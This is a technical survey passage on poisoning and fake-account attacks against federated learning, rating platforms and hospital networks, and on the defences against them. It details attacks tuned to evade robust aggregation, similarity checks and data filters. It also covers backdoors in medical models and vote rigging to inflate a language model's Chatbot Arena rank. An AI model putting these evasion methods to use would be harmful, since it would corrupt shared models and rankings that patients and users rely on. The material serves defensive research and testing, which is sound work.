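*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested this remedy with simulated hospitals. A trusted issuer, such as a health ministry, checks each hospital and signs a digital credential for it. In every round, each hospital registers a fingerprint of its update on a blockchain, where a program accepts registrations only from hospitals with a valid credential. The server discards any update without a registered fingerprint.

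The model predicted which patients would die in hospital. The researchers divided 546,028 real admissions among ten simulated hospitals with very different sizes and death rates. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and averaging without an attack gave 0.874. Fake hospitals joined in round 10 of 50. The table shows the final AUC with ten fake and ten real hospitals.

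| Defence | Fakes send one random vector | Fakes add independent noise to it | Fakes train on real records with inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold (similarity check) | 0.89 | failed | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With only five fakes, a third of all participants, the three robust rules withstood every attack.

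The result in the last row comes from access control alone. The program rejected all 15,785 registration attempts by fake accounts, so the fakes had no effect on training. As Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, the design guarantees this result as long as the issuer is honest, nobody steals its signing key, and the server uses exactly the registered updates. Their threat model excludes a corrupt issuer, attempts to overload the blockchain, and licensed hospitals that poison their own updates.

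They measured the effect of dishonest licensed hospitals anyway. When the largest hospital inverted its labels, the average AUC over three runs fell to 0.75, although two runs were barely affected and the third ended at 0.48. When the two largest hospitals inverted their labels, the average AUC was 0.41. Aggregating with the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean restored the AUC to 0.89 in both cases. The identity check keeps honest hospitals in the majority, so the median can limit the damage from the dishonest minority.

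Registration added about 1% to the training time on a local test machine. At the prices the paper assumes, fees for a round with ten hospitals would be $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Since the scheme trusts the server to aggregate correctly, the server could also check the credentials itself, so the blockchain mainly adds a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

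Where no authority can check participants, existing members can vouch for new ones. Unlimited vouching fails, as Douceur showed, but a quota helps. Suppose a newcomer needs q vouchers and each member may vouch for at most k newcomers. If D members are dishonest, they and their fakes together can issue at most k vouchers per identity, so their number X satisfies

X ≤ D + kX/q, and hence X ≤ D/(1 − k/q) if k < q

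With D = 10, q = 5 and k = 2, the attacker can have at most 16 identities. But the quota restricts honest growth just as much, so 1,000 honest members could never grow beyond 1,666 by vouching alone. The limit of 16 also holds only if honest members don't vouch for fakes, because every five careless vouches let in one more.

### Reputation: how participants have behaved

A reputation system admits newcomers but gives them less influence until they have proved useful. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), participants train a model without a central server. At least three evaluators test each update on public validation data and decide by majority whether it improves accuracy. Each participant has two running totals, a for helpful updates and b for unhelpful ones, both starting at 1. After every round, both totals shrink by 5%, and one of them grows by 1. The reputation a/(a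 + b) determines the participant's weight in aggregation, its chance of selection and its voting power.

Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 machines, 200 of which trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. When 20% of participants sent reversed gradients, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for the best alternative without a central server. Most of these results come from single runs, and they don't claim that such a small difference is significant.

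In a separate test, 300 fake identities joined 1,000 honest machines in voting on whether to accept new models. The vote was correct 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by reputation, 62.8% when each newcomer had to solve a computational puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on an initial stake.

The formula gives newcomers more influence than this result suggests. A new identity starts with a reputation of 0.5, while an established honest machine has about 0.85, so 1,700 fakes have as much total weight as 1,000 honest machines. The system also keeps newcomers out of the most important votes for 100 cycles, but an attacker can wait until that period ends.

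An attacker can also behave well at first and attack later. Jia and colleagues name this problem but leave its analysis to future work. Under their formula, a participant with a long perfect record has a reputation close to 1, which falls to 0.95ᵏ after k harmful updates in a row. The attacker can therefore send 13 harmful updates before their reputation drops below a newcomer's.

Reputation of this kind also requires validation data with correct answers. A platform that learns opinions has no such data, and scoring users by their agreement with the majority would penalise those who honestly hold minority views.

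### Coordination: participants who are too alike

Robust rules tend to trust participants who agree with one another, but agreement can also be a sign of fakes. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, propose a defence called FoolsGold that uses this sign. It works without an estimate of the number of attackers:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
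2. It compares every two of these sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. It gives participants with a very close match little or no weight. A correction protects participants whose closest match has an even closer match elsewhere.

Suppose two honest participants have the sums (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two fakes both have (1, 1). The fakes have a similarity of 1 to each other, so they get no weight. The honest participants have a similarity of 0.71 to the fakes, which the correction reduces to 0.5, and they get full weight after rescaling.

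In one experiment with images of digits, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake accounts on a system with ten honest participants. The conditions were favourable, because each honest participant held images of a different digit. But FoolsGold also worked against five fakes when all ten honest participants held random samples of every digit. Sampling noise still made the honest participants less alike than the fakes.

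FoolsGold goes wrong when honest participants' updates are more similar than attackers' updates. If two honest participants both have the summed update (1, 0) and a single attacker has (0, 1), the honest participants lose all their weight and the attacker keeps full weight. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, and in one such test it also penalised an honest participant. They suggest adding MultiKrum against single attackers. FoolsGold can't work at all for a model with one parameter, since any two positive numbers have a cosine similarity of 1.

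The middle column of the hospital table shows the same failure in a larger experiment. Noise made the fake hospitals' updates less alike than those of the real hospitals, whose patient data produced similar updates. In a run with only five such fakes, their share of the total weight rose from a third in round 10 to 100% by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.46.

Attackers can make their updates dissimilar without weakening their combined effect. For example, (1, 1, z) and (1, 1, −z) add up to (2, 2, 0) for any z, and their similarity is zero when z = √2. Fung and colleagues counter this by comparing only the parameters that matter most for predictions. In their digit experiment, the attack succeeded when the comparison included all parameters and failed when it included fewer than about 10% of them. At 1%, honest participants began to look like coordinated attackers, and accuracy fell.

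Fake accounts can also monitor how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned ones only while the similarity is low. If they can do so in a quarter of the rounds, they need about four times as many accounts for the same influence. With enough accounts, this attack defeats FoolsGold, so the defence still depends on a limit on the number of fakes. It also needs a history for each participant, and accounts can escape theirs by leaving and returning under new names. The server has to see every individual update, so the system can't use encryption that reveals only their sum.

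### Influence: how much one account can change

Caps limit what an account can do, whatever its owner intends. In federated averaging, a participant's weight depends on how many examples it declares, and a fake account can declare any number. Honest counts can also be very uneven. In one version of the hospital experiment, the largest hospital held 19% of all admissions. A cap on weights would have limited the damage from inverted labels there, but would also have made less use of the largest honest data set.

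A rating platform can cap the number of items one account influences. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 fake accounts, each item has 50 genuine ratings, and the platform counts at most 20 ratings per account. The attacker's 20,000 ratings could then make up half the ratings on 400 items. Without the cap, the same accounts could control every such item on the platform. The cap therefore protects the platform as a whole much better than it protects any particular item.

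Clipping limits the length of an update. Tertulino and colleagues tested a version that shortens any update longer than that round's median to the median length. With ten fakes sending long random vectors, the AUC was 0.88. With 15, the fakes were in the majority and determined the median length, and the AUC fell to 0.44. Clipping did not help against fakes that trained on inverted labels, because their updates had ordinary lengths. With five such fakes, the AUC was 0.74, the same as with plain averaging.

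A fixed threshold Δ can't shift in this way, but small changes to the average still add up. If 1,000 of 11,000 accounts are fake, they can move the average by about 0.09Δ per round, or about 9Δ over 100 rounds if they always push in the same direction and honest participants' updates don't counteract them.

The geometric median limits each participant's influence without needing a threshold, because everyone pulls on it with one unit of force. In one dimension, this removes any reason to exaggerate. If the median rating of a restaurant is 6, someone who thinks it deserves an 8 has the same effect by reporting 8 as by reporting 10.

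With two or more dimensions, users can gain by misreporting the direction of their opinion. Suppose the median is at the centre of a map, with 40 users one unit to its left, 40 to its right, 10 above and 10 below. The 80 users on the left and right resist vertical moves, and the other 20 resist horizontal ones. A small additional pull with components (p, q) therefore moves the median by about (p/20, q/80).

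Another user wants the median to move far, two steps up for every step to the right. An honest report moves it 0.020 in that direction. If the user instead claims to want two steps to the right for every step up, the median moves mostly sideways, where resistance is weak, but it also moves 0.025 in the direction the user really wants, 25% more than with the honest report.

If the resistance in the stiffest direction is c times that in the weakest, a lie can increase a single user's progress by a factor of at most about

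(1 + c)/(2√c)

This is 1.25 for c = 4, as in the example, and about 5 for c = 100. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) proved a limit of this kind in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. With many users, the most that one user can gain depends on how the users' preferences are distributed, but no single limit holds for all distributions and group sizes.

The same paper suggests changing how the median measures distance to reduce the incentive to lie. Taking the ordinary median of each coordinate is another solution for users who only want the result as close as possible to their own opinion. Neither method helps against fake accounts, because a user with 100 accounts counts as 100 users.

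### Computation: proof that an update follows from data

Cryptography can stop participants from sending updates that they didn't compute from permitted data. Boudou and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The participant commits to a data set before training, then proves with each update that the committed data lie within the permitted range and that the update was computed from them.

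Committing to the data in advance also stops attackers from creating new poisoned data after seeing each version of the model. The earlier comparison of false gradients with false data showed that such a proof helps neural networks trained with Adam much more than linear or logistic models.

The proof doesn't show that the data are true. The fake hospitals that inverted the labels of real records could have passed the check, because they computed their updates correctly. The proof also doesn't prevent an attacker from committing to a different false data set for each of 100 accounts. The system still needs a learning method that tolerates poisoned data, as Boudou and colleagues point out.

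The blockchain fingerprints in the hospital system show that the server received the update the hospital registered, but not how the hospital computed it.

### Test against an attacker who knows the defence

The hospital experiment also shows how easily a test can favour the wrong defence. Tertulino and colleagues varied the noise that ten fakes added to their common vector. With no noise, Krum failed and FoolsGold worked. With a little noise, both worked but the median failed. With a lot of noise, Krum worked and FoolsGold failed. An attacker who knows the defence can choose the level that defeats it, so a test should do the same:

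1. Fix the defence and all its settings before the test begins.
2. Tell the attacker what they are. Weaker attackers can be tested later, to see how much secrecy adds.
3. Let the attacker search for the most harmful input that the defence accepts, and try several kinds of harm.
4. Vary the share of dishonest participants, including shares above the expected one, and the amount of disagreement among honest participants.
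5. Train for as many rounds as the real system would, because small errors can accumulate.
6. Report how far the model moved towards the attacker's target as well as its accuracy, and show individual runs as well as averages.

The server's estimate of f, the number of fakes, should be one of the fixed settings. Tertulino and colleagues set f to its true value in the robust rules, as far as the rules allowed. A real server has to guess f, so its defence may do worse than in their tests.

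*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) showed how much the search in step 3 matters. The attacker estimates the honest average, picks a harmful direction, and searches for the distance in that direction that does the most damage. Against Krum, the false update has to be the one selected, and against MultiKrum, all the false updates have to be among those selected. The trimmed mean and the median don't require any update to be selected, so the attacker looks for the distance that moves the output furthest.

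The table compares these tuned attacks with an earlier attack that also assumes the attacker knows the rule. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20% of participants were dishonest.

| Data and rule | Earlier attack | Tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 20.5 | 33.9 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| MNIST, median | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 1.8 | 23.4 |
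| Purchase, median | 0.2 | 11.0 |

The median would have seemed almost immune on Purchase if it had been tested only with the earlier attack. The direction of the attack matters too. Under Krum, pushing directly against the honest average made the model useless on Purchase but increased accuracy on MNIST.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed attacks for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. In one of them, a false update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In high dimension, a false update can meet this constraint and still be far from the honest average. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates, two of them are about s√(2d) apart, so a false update can be s√d from the honest average. In the earlier example from *A Little Is Enough*, the liars moved every coordinate by 0.32s,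 a total distance of 0.32s√d, which is about a third of what this constraint allows.

The paper's own defence finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with one type of network, it reduced the largest loss of accuracy from 36.8 to 6.1 points. This figure is more credible than most because the researchers designed an attack against their defence, and it was the most damaging one in the test. However, the theoretical guarantee requires the honest participants' data to be identically distributed. With handwriting from different people, the paper claims a substantial advantage only when the attacker can't see the honest updates.

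### Poison that passes the filter

Data filters need the same kind of test. These filters remove unusual training examples, such as those far from their nearest neighbours or those with a high loss. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, who developed the KKT attack mentioned earlier, tested such filters by looking for the most harmful poisoned examples that would pass them.

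Such a filter can fail because it learns what is normal from data that already include the poison. Suppose it removes any point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away. It would remove a single poisoned point far from the honest data, but keep six copies of that point, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Grouping poisoned points together was one of the two ideas behind the attacks.

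With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the data filters failed, so testing only those would have made the data filters look effective.

A filter can still help if the poison can't influence its limits. In the regression with one slope, lowering the largest accepted label from 10 to 6 forced the attacker to use five times as many poisoned points. A useful test would report how the required amount of poison changes with the limit, rather than how many known bad examples the filter catches.

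### Small errors over many rounds

An attack can look weak in any single round and still ruin the model. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) observes that in many earlier attacks, the false updates from different rounds partly cancel out. Under the attack from *MPAF*, for example, more than 35% of the coordinates of the false updates changed sign from one round to the next.

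Suppose an attack moves a parameter by δ in each of 3,000 rounds. If it always pushes in the same direction, the net change is 3,000δ. If it has a 35% chance of reversing direction after each round, the net change is typically about 75δ. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by pushing consistently, although these figures leave out honest participants, whose updates may counteract the attack.

In PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, the fake accounts send updates in the same random direction throughout, chosen at the start. The updates must also be small enough for the server to accept, which the attacker judges only from the published models. The attacker needs no genuine data or knowledge of the defence.

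The main experiments had 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, so fakes made up 17% of the total. The table shows the final model's error rate. The fourth column gives the best result from five older attacks that had access to every honest update.

| Data and defence | No attack | *MPAF* | Best older attack with full view | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MultiKrum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
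| MNIST, trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% | 88.7% |
| MNIST, FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clipping | 35.0% | 90.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 8.4% | 35.1% | 70.0% | 53.9% |
| Purchase, FLAME | 12.3% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data, and FLAME combines clustering with clipping. An error rate of 90% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is no better than guessing. Other attacks were sometimes stronger than PoisonedFL, as the fifth row shows, so a good test should include several. On CIFAR-10, fake participants equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough to defeat all the tested defences except MultiKrum and FLAME.

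The length of a test can change how harmful an attack appears. In one experiment with the trimmed mean on MNIST, an older attack pushed the model in a fairly consistent direction for nearly 1,000 rounds and caused a high error. The attack then began to reverse direction, and the model recovered. Stopping the test at round 1,000 would have made the attack look far more harmful than running it for 3,000 rounds.

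Xie and colleagues also tested defences designed against PoisonedFL. One looked for participants whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. It detected the fakes at first, but stopped working once the fakes reversed about 8% of their signs at random, and the attack still ruined the model. A check for fakes with identical updates failed in the same way after the attacker added enough noise. These defences would have looked successful if the researchers hadn't let the attacker respond.

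### Measure the drift as well as the accuracy

Accuracy shows only part of what an attacker achieved. If θ\* is the target model, a simple measure of drift is

progress = 1 − (distance from the attacked model to θ\*)/(distance from the honest model to θ\*)

In the regression example, honest training gives a slope of 2 and the attacker wants 5. If the defence holds the slope to 2.6, the attacker's progress is 1 − 2.4/3, or 20%. Plotting this value after each round shows whether the defence has stopped the drift or only slowed it. If progress is 20% after 1,000 rounds and 40% after 2,000, the defence is only slowing the drift.

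Distances between parameters can be misleading for neural networks, so it is better to take the inputs on which the honest model and the target disagree and count how often the attacked model gives the target's answer. If the attack aims at a single error, such as the sandal classified as a sneaker, the test should report that prediction separately.

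## Two worked threat models: an open rating platform and a closed hospital group

Before defenders can test a system against an informed attacker, they have to write down what that attacker wants and can do. The form below has eight entries, and each answer should be specific enough that someone else could show it to be wrong.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Goal | The harm or the target model that the attacker wants |
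| Means | What the attacker can submit: false gradients, false data or only false labels |
| Knowledge | What the attacker can see, including the defence |
| Identities | The number of genuine, fake and compromised participants, in total and for each separate result |
| Budget and duration | How much the attacker can spend, and how long the attack lasts |
| Honest disagreement | How far honest participants differ, in the units of the result |
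| Model size | The number of parameters and the amount of honest data |
| Protected quantity and pass mark | What the defender promises to protect, and the largest acceptable change |

The two cases below are invented, including their numbers, but data from real platforms and hospital networks suggest that the numbers are realistic.

### An open rating platform

On this platform, anyone can open an account and rate restaurants from 0 to 10.

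| Entry | Open rating platform (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Goal | Raise one restaurant's score from 6 to at least 8 |
| Means | False ratings from 0 to 10, one per account and restaurant |
| Knowledge | All published scores and the aggregation rule |
| Identities | 10,000 genuine raters and 1,000 fakes; the restaurant has 50 genuine ratings |
| Budget and duration | $1,000 for accounts, and one month |
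| Honest disagreement | Up to 10 points, the whole scale |
| Model size | One score per restaurant, and a linear recommendation model with 20,000 parameters |
| Protected quantity and pass mark | Every published score stays within 1 point of the genuine raters' mean |

At the price and survival rate assumed earlier, the budget pays for 1,000 fake accounts, or 9% of all accounts. Tripadvisor (2025) reports a similar proportion of fraud. In 2024, users submitted 31.1 million reviews and the company counted 2.7 million fraudulent ones, which is 8.7% if the total includes them. This figure counts reviews rather than accounts and leaves out any fraud that Tripadvisor missed.

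Of that fraud, 54% came from owners, employees and others connected with a business who wanted to boost its ranking. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers buy five-star reviews and found no sellers buying negative ones. To attack a competitor, a seller would have to pay for the competitor's product, and other competitors would share the benefit. A false restaurant rating, however, costs the same whether it is good or bad. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hotels and restaurants with close competitors appeared to receive more fake negative reviews. The platform should therefore fill in a second form for an attacker who wants to lower a rival's score.

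The same paper cites a study of Amazon in which purchased reviews raised ratings only temporarily but still increased sales. An attacker can therefore benefit even if the platform later corrects the score, so the platform has to meet the pass mark throughout the month.

Suppose first that all 11,000 accounts rate the same restaurant. By the two-worlds argument, no rule can guarantee an error below 1,000/10,000, or one tenth, of the spread of honest ratings. If honest ratings can cover the whole scale, this limit is one point, equal to the pass mark.

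But the restaurant under attack has only 50 genuine ratings. If all the fakes rate it 10, the average rises from 6 to 9.8 and the median rises to 10. The fakes are in the majority, so no aggregation rule can recover the genuine raters' opinion. It is normal for an item to have this few ratings, even on large platforms. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies the system in which users of X rate notes that add context to misleading posts. Its data contain 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes, an average of 71 per note.

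A rule can still limit how far the fakes move a score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, measure all ratings from a default score and choose the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − rating|

Each rater can then move the result by at most L, so F fakes can move it by at most F · L. With L = 0.001, the 1,000 fakes can move the score by at most one point. But the same limit applies to genuine raters. If the default is 5 and all 50 genuine raters give the restaurant an 8, its score is 5.05 even without an attack, which is below the pass mark.

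The platform therefore has to reduce the number of fakes. If vetting lets only 20 through, the floor is 20/50 of the honest spread. That is four points if genuine ratings cover the whole scale, and 1.2 points if they all lie within three points of one another. With 200 genuine ratings covering the whole scale, the floor falls to one point, so the platform could withhold any score based on fewer than 220 ratings.

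This is a minimum, and a practical rule may need more data. Allouah and colleagues also propose a rule that returns the ordinary mean once there are 8Δ/L ratings, where Δ is the largest possible distance from the default. L has to be 0.05 for 20 fakes to move the result by at most one point. With Δ = 5, the rule then needs 800 ratings to guarantee that it returns the mean.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tournesol, an open platform where users compare YouTube videos, vets accounts. Tournesol trusts users who have an e-mail address at a domain where one person can't easily get many addresses. These users can vouch for others, but one user's vouches can add at most four full votes, however many accounts that user vouches for. If four trusted users become dishonest, they and the accounts they bring in have at most 4 + 16 = 20 votes.

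Tournesol also lets users without enough trust share some voting power on each video, equal to two votes plus 10% of the trusted votes. If the restaurant's 50 genuine raters were all trusted, 1,000 unvetted fakes would share seven votes and raise a weighted average from 6 to only 6.5. On a restaurant that no trusted user has rated, the fakes would determine the score.

A platform should check its estimate of 20 fakes by trying to buy some. The British consumer organisation Which? signed up with review brokers undercover, and its fake reviews appeared on Google, which said it scans every review before publication. Vetting also doesn't stop the owner's friends from posting reviews, because they have genuine accounts.

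The recommendation model needs a separate check because of its size. With one poisoned data point for every ten honest ones, Hoang's theorem on manipulating linear models requires at least 16,900 parameters, and this model has 20,000. But for a model of this size, the theorem also requires 1.24 billion honest data points, and the platform has one million if each genuine rater rates 100 restaurants. The alternative condition for smaller data sets requires about 2.3 million poisoned ratings, while the fake accounts supply 100,000 at 100 ratings each.

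Neither condition holds, so the theorem does not apply to this platform, but it is still a reason to be careful. The rough estimate from the balance of forces suggests that about 5,700 poisoned ratings could be enough under idealised assumptions. The platform should at least test whether a smaller model is harder to manipulate.

### A closed hospital group

Twelve hospitals train a neural network that estimates from a chest scan whether a patient has lung cancer. An intruder has taken over one hospital's database.

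| Entry | Closed hospital group (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the network miss a rare type of cancer, or any cancer on scans with a certain mark |
| Means | False scans and diagnoses, fixed before training; software enforces correct computation |
| Knowledge | The training program, the shared model in every round and one hospital's genuine patients |
| Identities | Twelve known hospitals, one of them compromised |
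| Budget and duration | Several months of access to one database; 30 rounds of training |
| Honest disagreement | Between 5% and 15% of scanned patients have cancer, depending on the hospital |
| Model size | Several million parameters, and about 130 training patients per hospital |
| Protected quantity and pass mark | The share of cancers detected falls by at most 5 percentage points at any hospital, with or without the mark |

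The closed hospital group is based on ARGOS, a network of twelve hospitals in eight countries. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (Choudhury, Volmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how ARGOS trained a neural network to outline lung tumours, using data from 1,606 patients for training and 472 for testing. Members obtained ethical approval, signed an agreement and ran the same packaged program. The server accepted a hospital's model only with a token valid for that round.

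Such a token shows that a known hospital sent the model, but not that the hospital computed it correctly. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* describes a group of eight German university hospitals that used passwords, encrypted connections and a list of approved internet addresses. These safeguards have the same limitation. The hypothetical group also requires each hospital to prove that it computed correctly, which rules out false gradients and leaves poisoned data as the main threat.

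To see what poisoned data can do, suppose the group only wants to learn the average cancer rate. The eleven honest hospitals have rates of 5%, 6% and so on up to 15%, with a mean of 10%. If the compromised hospital labels every patient as having cancer, its computation is correct, but the average of all twelve rates rises to 17.5%. A trimmed mean with f = 1 gives 10.5%.

The floor for this group is 1/11 of the honest spread, or 0.9 percentage points. The worst case occurs when one honest hospital is very different from the rest. For example, if ten honest hospitals have a rate of 5% and an honest specialist centre has 15%, the honest mean is 5.9%. If the compromised hospital also reports 5%, a rule that protects against one liar has to ignore the specialist centre and return 5%.

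Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. If eleven hospitals all had a true cancer rate of 10% and about 134 patients each, their highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about eight points apart. With ten times as many patients, the gap would typically be 2.6 points. More data would not remove real differences between the hospitals' patients, so the group needs to estimate how much of the spread is due to chance.

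The floor also depends on how many hospitals train together. ARGOS trained one model with seven hospitals and another with six, and one hospital took part in both. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* describes a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, and *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* mentions a brain tumour project with 71. The table shows the floor for each group if one member is compromised.

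| Group | Members | Floor, as a share of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| ARGOS, all hospitals | 12 | 9% |
| ARGOS, larger training group | 7 | 17% |
| ARGOS, smaller training group | 6 | 20% |
| German university hospitals | 8 | 14% |
| Nordic–Baltic network | 9 | 13% |
| Brain tumour project | 71 | 1.4% |

None of these figures rules out a backdoor, because honest scans don't contain the mark that triggers it, so the network can't learn from them to ignore it. *Secure yet fragile* reports experiments on small medical images in which a backdoor in a model trained by plain federated averaging worked on up to 100% of images with the trigger. Hoang's theorem helps little here because it doesn't cover neural networks.

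### Different defences and different tests

The rating platform can't check whether thousands of strangers ate at a restaurant, so it has to limit how many accounts an attacker can get and how much those accounts can change one score. The hospital group already knows its members, so it can concentrate on their data.

One defence is to compare a random sample of each hospital's records with the original scans and laboratory reports, using copies that the intruder can't alter. If 13 of 134 records are false, a check of 22 has a 91% chance of finding at least one. If only five are false, the chance is 60%. An audit is therefore less reliable against a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

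The group should also cap the weight of its largest hospital and use an aggregation rule that tolerates one dishonest member. ARGOS used plain averaging, but its aggregation server received each hospital's model separately, so the server could have computed a median instead. Choudhury and colleagues suggest encrypting the models in future for privacy, which would make a median harder to compute.

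Audits require the hospitals' consent. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* argues that the Nordic–Baltic network's success depended far more on governance and trust than on sophisticated algorithms. An agreement between hospitals could specify who may inspect records and when the group may exclude a member.

To test its defences, the platform should attack the restaurants with the fewest ratings among those whose scores it publishes. It should report the largest change in any score, because an average over all restaurants would hide a successful attack on one of them. It should try both raising and lowering scores, with 20 fake accounts and with more.

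The hospital group can test each member as the attacker in turn, once with false diagnoses and once with marked scans. A round of ARGOS training took about 40 minutes, and the models stopped improving after 26 rounds. Testing all twelve hospitals both ways would take 24 runs of that length, or about 17 days, not counting the time to send models back and forth.

However, ARGOS may have too few test patients for this pass mark. It had 472, or about 39 per hospital, so a drop of five percentage points would mean two more missed tumours at one hospital. With 400 test patients per hospital, the same drop would mean 20, which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

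### Faults in published threat models

Some researchers choose the number of attackers, f, to suit the defence. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with 9 dishonest participants among 39, the most that its guarantee allows. This is a fair test of the guarantee, but it doesn't show how many participants a real attacker could control. A reader should look for an independent estimate of f and for results with f above and below the limit.

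Simulations by Truong and colleagues show how much can change at that limit. They ran the Community Notes algorithm on 20,000 notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The algorithm removes raters who disagree too often with its own decisions. This filter generally worked well when bad raters misbehaved consistently and made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, they had shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them, and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

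A threat model can also treat honest participants as more alike than they are. Farhadkhani and colleagues criticise earlier work on collaborative learning for assuming that all honest users would label every example alike, which is very unrealistic for content moderation. In the Community Notes simulations, coordinated bad raters suppressed 90% of the helpful notes they targeted once they made up between 5% and 19% of all raters. The share needed depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. A simulation that added fake accounts to a population of identical honest raters would therefore overstate the system's robustness.

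Data can also be unrealistically complete. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. In the larger simulations, where each rater saw only some of the notes, it generally left more than 40% unpublished, even without bad raters. Other settings also differed, so missing ratings may not explain the entire gap.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure if the attacker has a narrow goal. In the simulations, when about 20% of raters coordinated against notes with a particular political slant, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes with that slant. Other notes were unaffected, and the share of unhelpful notes that it published hardly changed. Publication rates would have revealed the attack, since they fell from about 20% to 1% for the targeted notes. However, a platform has to know each note's slant to notice this,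 and the algorithm's own estimate of slant can be inaccurate. *Secure yet fragile* avoids a similar fault by reporting how often its backdoors succeed separately from accuracy on clean images.

Many evaluations assume an attacker who doesn't know the defence. That assumption is hard to justify for Community Notes or ARGOS, whose code is public. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) shows how much such knowledge can help. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. An obvious attack is to vote only when one of the answers comes from the model being promoted. But a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores, so votes in other comparisons can help it too, and attacks that also used these votes were far more efficient. Similarly, Hoang argues that label flipping is too weak an attack to be the standard test for poisoning.

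Finally, a threat model may count attackers across the whole system when each result depends on only a few participants. The experiments on Chatbot Arena used about 1.7 million genuine votes, but a few hundred new ones were enough to improve a model's rank because they only had to close the gap to the next model.

The same fault can occur in a hospital group. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical attack in which one compromised institution among 20 to 50 makes the shared model misclassify rare cancers everywhere. Suppose only three of the twelve hospitals in the constructed example treat one rare cancer, and one of the three is compromised. For that cancer, the floor is 1/2 of the honest spread instead of 1/11. If only two hospitals treat it and one is compromised, there is no guarantee.
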